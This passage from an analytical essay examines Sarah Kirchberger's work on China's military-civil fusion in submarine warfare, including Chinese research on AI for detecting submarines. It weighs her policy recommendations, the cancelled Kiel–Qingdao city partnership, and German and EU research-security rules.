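In May 2015 a delegation led by a vice-president of the academy visited the centre. GEOMAR wrote on its website that the guests were particularly interested in its work on underwater acoustics, electromagnetics and robotics, and in how researchers use these techniques to study marine resources, map the seabed and investigate natural hazards. Either a navy or a group of marine geologists could plausibly be interested in these subjects. The visit is an example of the access that worries Kirchberger, but it does not show that a transfer took place, and she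 does not identify any GEOMAR data or equipment that went on to the PLA.

The ASPI tracker did not yet exist at the time, so GEOMAR could not have used it. In 2019, Joske still named the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its dozens of institutes as a gap in the database. ASPI added detailed profiles of the academy and its affiliates in the 2025 expansion, when it also revised its risk ratings. It has since put most of the tracker behind a paywall, which makes a quick check harder for a small university department.

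### Her remarks on AI

Artificial intelligence is a small part of Kirchberger's work on undersea warfare. A maritime security conference programme printed in Naval Forces (2021) lists a half-hour talk by her on the "weaponization" of AI at sea. The testimony and the German article mention AI in only a few sentences, mostly about what Chinese institutions are researching or discussing.

One example, which Kirchberger takes from Elsa Kania, is a forum in Qingdao in April 2018, billed as the first on military-civil fusion in the AI industry. Harbin Engineering University convened it, and participants discussed intelligent underwater robots, fast unmanned boats, "smart ships" and target recognition. The university belongs to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with deep roots in the arms industry, and Joske links it to five espionage or export-control cases. The agenda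 is decent evidence that people in the field connected AI with military-civil fusion, but it doesn't show much about working systems.

In a single table entry in her testimony, Kirchberger also lists the Institute of Acoustics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as doing research on AI for submarine command systems, to give commanders "intelligent support". She doesn't say what the software would advise on or whether any submarine carries it.

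She writes more about a cloud platform for ocean data and AI that the academy's Institute of Oceanology runs. When it opened in 2021, Chinese state media reported that it offered 353 sets of data from ship surveys, measurements from moored buoys and satellites, 500 sets of software, and a service for developing AI applications. Kirchberger considers it obviously useful for undersea warfare. That is fair given the physics, but she infers it from the platform's contents and names no naval user. The platform also includes open and internationally shared data, so part of what it adds is easier access to data already available elsewhere.

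Her most general point is about the sensor networks used in modern anti-submarine warfare. Ships, helicopters, drones, buoys and fixed hydrophones listen together, and some send out sound for others to pick up. They produce so much data that navies want AI to filter it into a near-real-time picture of what is underwater. Kirchberger is describing the general direction of the technology. China is building a network of this kind, the "Blue Ocean Information Network", to make parts of the South and East China Seas "transparent", but she does not assess any AI in it.

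A later Chinese study combines ocean data and AI more directly than any of her own examples. In September 2025, Fakti's *Can no submarine escape China anymore?* described a system that combines signals from sonar buoys and underwater microphones with water temperature and salinity. In computer simulations, it found the submarine about 95 percent of the time. An American professor of naval warfare told the German broadcaster DW that AI makes submarine hunting more successful, but that a fully connected system still seemed too optimistic because the underwater environment is so complex. If Chinese engineers get such a system to work at sea, it will need up-to-date temperature and salinity data for the waters it covers, which will give the navy more reason to want oceanographers' measurements.

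## Her recommendations and how other analysts differ

Kirchberger's German article ends by demanding that Western countries stop transfers of knowledge and technology that help Chinese undersea warfare, and that they do more to fight illegal methods of transfer. The measures she then proposes are much milder. Most would give companies and scientists better information and leave the decision to them. She had already made nearly all of these proposals in her April 2023 testimony to the US commission. The proposals are also much narrower than *The China Plan*, the 2021 paper in which she and the American strategist Hans Binnendijk argued for a common transatlantic approach to China.

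### A database, case studies and courses

Her main proposal is a public database of organizations known to contribute to Chinese undersea warfare. It would cover civilian firms as well as arms makers and list each organization's other names and shareholdings.

A table in Kirchberger's testimony suggests that existing lists leave out many of the relevant organizations. It names 33 that contribute to Chinese submarine warfare and marks those on the US Entity List. By her marks, 16 were on it in April 2023, 15 apparently were not, and two have no mark. The 16 listed organizations are all research institutes or academies. The 15 apparently unlisted ones include the three submarine yards, the factory that builds the German diesel under licence and the company that makes the Stirling engine. The ASPI tracker has a similar gap, since it covers research bodies well but not necessarily businesses.

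Such a database would mostly help people who want to avoid risky deals but can't tell whom they are dealing with. It would need constant updating. China Haiphong alone has had three names since 1993, and a group with one subsidiary on the list can trade through another. Kirchberger doesn't say who should run the database or pay for it. Free access can't be taken for granted either, given ASPI's paywall.

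She also wants intelligence and law enforcement officers to hold workshops for industry on real cases, both those in which companies failed to follow export controls and those in which no controls existed. ATB Schorch might be a good case to discuss, since nobody in her account accuses the sellers of breaking a rule. She especially wants the workshops to reach the people who handle everyday business with Chinese partners. She thinks a standard checklist wouldn't work because methods of acquiring technology change too often.

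Kirchberger suggests courses for scientists modelled on the national defence courses that Finland has run since 1961 for leading people in politics, business and public life. She would keep the format but teach participants to recognize how ordinary products and research affect national security, rather than how to prepare society for a crisis. She cites the courses' good reputation as evidence that they work. However, they are meant for senior people, so they would probably not reach a doctoral student who emails temperature profiles to Qingdao. The German article still calls for more awareness among ocean researchers but no longer mentions Finland.

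Cyber security is the only area in which she wants to make institutions act. Universities would have to adopt protections that are already normal in industry, such as two-factor authentication for email. The security services would offer training and, in the German version, also name contacts for researchers at particular risk. These measures would cost little and help against any intruder, although none of the transfers she documents in detail involved hacking.

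The US commission had also asked which foreign materials or technologies the United States and its allies could cut off in a war. Kirchberger replied that there is too little information about China's stockpiles in the open literature to answer. Chinese battery engineers have pointed to one possible example. They warn that lithium-ion batteries for submarines could leave China's navy dependent on imported nickel and cobalt, and recommend a version made with iron and phosphate instead.

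Western restraint can have only a limited effect. Kirchberger told the commission that more Russian design help would be a decisive factor in how quickly China catches up, and a database for German exporters would not affect that help.

### The Kiel–Qingdao partnership

Kirchberger's institute took a firmer position in 2023, when its home city, Kiel, was negotiating a formal partnership with Qingdao. The institute objected that China could use the partnership to obtain technology and security-related information, according to *The Role of Cities in German China Policy*, an essay by the doctoral researcher Tim Hildebrandt published by China Observers. The two cities had worked together on sailing since 2006. Kiel is home to one of the German navy's three flotillas and to the dock where ThyssenKrupp Marine Systems builds submarines, as Baird Maritime notes. Qingdao is a Chinese naval port and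 home to several of the ocean institutes in Kirchberger's examples.

Hildebrandt attributes the objection to the institute and does not name Kirchberger. She was its head of Asia-Pacific strategy at the time and the argument is very close to hers, so she may well have helped to shape it. But that inference isn't enough to credit her personally with stopping the partnership.

Besides the institute's warning, the city faced pressure from political parties. SSW's *Städtepartnerschaft mit Qingdao sensibel und sorgfältig diskutieren* (2023), a press release from the party of the Danish and Frisian minorities, still supported the talks in April, but with safeguards against espionage and technology transfer. Two days before the local elections in May, the council voted to continue the talks, although the Christian Democrats had asked for a suspension (Table.Media's *Kiel debates partnership with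 Qingdao* (2023)). The case then made national headlines, and federal politicians got involved.

In July the Greens and Social Democrats, who were about to run the city together, gave up the plan. *Aus für Qingdao-Partnerschaft* (2023), the reaction from the minority party SSW, was mostly about politics. It called China a dictatorship, cited human rights, Taiwan and Russia's war in Ukraine, and said Kiel should concentrate on the Ukrainian city of Kherson. Baird Maritime's brief account says Kiel scrapped the plan after researchers warned that it could serve as cover for espionage. That order is correct, but an election and a national argument took place between the warning and the decision.

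Hildebrandt counts 84 German cities with Chinese partners. He does not want security to decide everything and argues that Berlin should not interfere too much in local affairs, partly because trade and personal contacts still have value. But he admits that city halls often lack the staff to examine these relationships, and he wants to train mayors and officials to recognize risks, which is close to what Kirchberger recommends.

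One of his examples also shows that the Kiel decision would be hard to turn into a rule. Duisburg began working with Wuhan in 1978, and Wuhan has a submarine yard too. If a submarine yard alone ruled out a partnership, Duisburg would have to end its own. The case against Kiel's partnership was stronger because Kiel also had submarine technology worth acquiring. But cancelling it did not by itself stop any exchange of data, because a city partnership is not a research contract.

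### Does fusion work?

Kirchberger shows that civilian and foreign technology has reached Chinese submarine builders. It is harder to say whether the fusion policy was responsible, because the Stirling engine, the Schorch takeover and the licensed German diesel all predate Xi's decision to make fusion a national strategy. Her method also starts with known contributors and works backwards through their connections. This is a good way to find out how a transfer happened, but it can't give a failure rate, because civilian firms that tried to sell to the navy and failed would not appear in her material.

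Elsa Kania, whose research Kirchberger uses for the M80B survey boat and the Qingdao AI forum, is more sceptical about the policy as a whole. In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), written for the Center for a New American Security, she and Lorand Laskai compared Chinese plans with what Chinese institutions had achieved. They found that the policy was incomplete and that Americans often overstated it. In their view, China was partly trying to catch up with the ties between universities, companies and the military that the United States already had. This kind of study is useful for showing how far results fall short of a slogan, but this one is almost six years old, and the gap may have narrowed.

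In 2025, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding tried to measure fusion directly by comparing China with the United States on four channels that link the civilian and military sides of an economy. He found China well behind. Comparing the two countries helps avoid the easy mistake of looking only at China and treating every link as a sign of unusual strength.

But a national measure can hide large differences between industries. In shipbuilding, CSSC owns both merchant and naval yards and has full order books, while American yards build very few large merchant ships. China could trail the United States overall and still have the advantage in the industry Kirchberger studies most.

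*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (September 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), instead examines purchases, using about 2,900 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. State arms groups and research institutes with long-standing military ties were still the leading suppliers. However, most organizations that won more than one contract were newer kinds of supplier, including many private companies without declared state owners.

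This is better evidence than a speech or a forum agenda because it shows that someone in the armed forces decided to buy something, but it doesn't show whether the product worked. Public notices also leave out secret contracts, which probably matter more for submarines than for office software, and a count gives a small order the same weight as a large one.

CSET's result fits with Ding's if China started far behind and has been catching up. It is less clear whether it contradicts Kania and Laskai. Private firms may have gained better access to the military since 2021, or AI may be an easier market for them than most, because a start-up can sell image-recognition software without owning heavy industrial facilities such as dry docks.

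The US government takes a harder line than any of these researchers. Congress requires the Pentagon to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States, and the Pentagon issued the latest one in June 2026. The law covers companies that China's armed forces own or control, as well as "military-civil fusion contributors" to the Chinese defence industry. A company can qualify as a contributor through its links to certain state programmes or agencies.

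In September 2025 a federal judge upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI. The company forbids military use of its drones, but the judge considered that irrelevant because the technology plainly had military applications. That test is reasonable for a government deciding whom to buy from, but it is weak evidence of whether fusion works, because a company can meet the legal definition without having improved any Chinese weapon. Neither a longer version of this list nor a longer Entity List would prove that the policy was succeeding.

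Kania and Laskai's caution about the policy as a whole and Kirchberger's concern about particular technologies both seem right on the evidence so far. A navy can benefit from one good engine or one useful survey even if the national system is inefficient.

### What German and EU rules require

European universities already have to obey export controls. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation requires a licence to send listed equipment, software or technology out of the EU, and emailing technical data can count as an export. The list includes many hydrophones and some sonars for mapping the seabed. But the controls on technology do not cover basic scientific research or information that is already public. A German institute might therefore need a licence to ship a hydrophone to Qingdao but not to publish temperature measurements with colleagues there.

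EU governments went further in May 2024, when they adopted a non-binding recommendation on research security. Under it, governments should help universities assess foreign partners and should build risk checks into research funding. Most member states have not turned it into binding national rules, according to Junusova and Hmaidi of MERICS. Germany has done little, they write, but the Netherlands has set up a national contact point where researchers can get advice.

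The European Commission has been stricter with its own money. In February 2026 it excluded Chinese research organizations from direct funding under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Horizon Europe has a budget of about €94 billion over seven years, or just over €13 billion a year. EU countries' research budgets totalled €128 billion in 2024, roughly ten times as much, so the Commission's funding rules do not cover most publicly funded research in the EU.

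Refusing to fund a Chinese partner also doesn't necessarily end the cooperation. The EU's BioClima project, launched in 2025, lets Chinese researchers take part with Chinese state funding, and the source of funding matters less to Kirchberger's argument than who receives the data.

German universities thus have a good deal of freedom, which the constitution also protects. A joint committee of the national academy Leopoldina and the German Research Foundation (DFG) advises them on research that others could misuse, but leaves the final decision to scientists and their institutions. Leopoldina's *Security-relevant research in times of geopolitical polarisation* (2025) announced the committee's fifth report, which deals with the tension between scientific freedom and security.

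### What universities should do

Junusova and Hmaidi think universities should examine each project, much as governments screen foreign investments. They argue that most Chinese research organizations now have ties to the military or the security services. If so, checking only the partner would flag almost every project without separating the dangerous ones from the harmless ones, so universities have to look at the technology as well.

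This is a problem for Kirchberger's database, which would describe organizations. The database could still supply half of what a project check needs, and the two proposals work better together. The MERICS commentary comes from a joint project with Kirchberger's institute, funded by the German research ministry, so its general agreement with her is not independent.

Junusova and Hmaidi's main example is Earth observation satellites, which climate researchers use to find sources of emissions and monitor permafrost. The same images can show the movement of ships and vehicles, and Junusova and Hmaidi say there is clear evidence that the PLA uses data from China's civilian satellites. Kirchberger cannot make as strong a claim about most of her ocean data.

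German science organizations generally also favour judging case by case, but they put more weight on the benefits of cooperation and want scientists to make the decision. Critics doubt that scientists are ready for this. Hennig and Fulda (2025) warn in *Blind spots in scientific cooperation with China* that German academics are still too naive about the country. Pils and Weber mention in *Die Debatte über Deutschlands Umgang mit China* that some universities no longer accept anyone with a grant from the China Scholarship Council, which answers to the Chinese education ministry. This rule is simpler and easy to enforce, but it excludes historians as well as sonar engineers.

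Suppose a German institute wants to work with a civilian institute in Qingdao to moor temperature and salinity sensors in the strait between Taiwan and the Philippines. Export law might place few restrictions on the project if the sensors are ordinary and the team publishes its results. A partner check might also find nothing, especially if the Qingdao institute has no known defence laboratory. A MERICS-style project review should flag the location, because Chinese submarines use such straits to reach the Pacific. Kirchberger would regard the project as potentially dual-use from the start. A university committee would probably ask the same questions she would, but might approve the project if the measurements were important enough for climate research.

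Better evidence of what the Chinese navy gets from civilian institutes could settle part of this disagreement. Kirchberger's case for caution would be much weaker if the navy almost never asked for their data, but the science organizations would find it harder to defend most joint surveys near China if the navy routinely collected everything.

The remaining disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable, and people who accept all the facts above could still differ on it. Refusing a project also has drawbacks, and these are growing. Junusova and Hmaidi note that China becomes a more important partner for Europe as the United States withdraws from climate research. They ask whether a joint breakthrough in climate science would be acceptable if it also improved China's military capabilities, and leave the question open. Kirchberger considers it unacceptable, at least where submarines might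 benefit.
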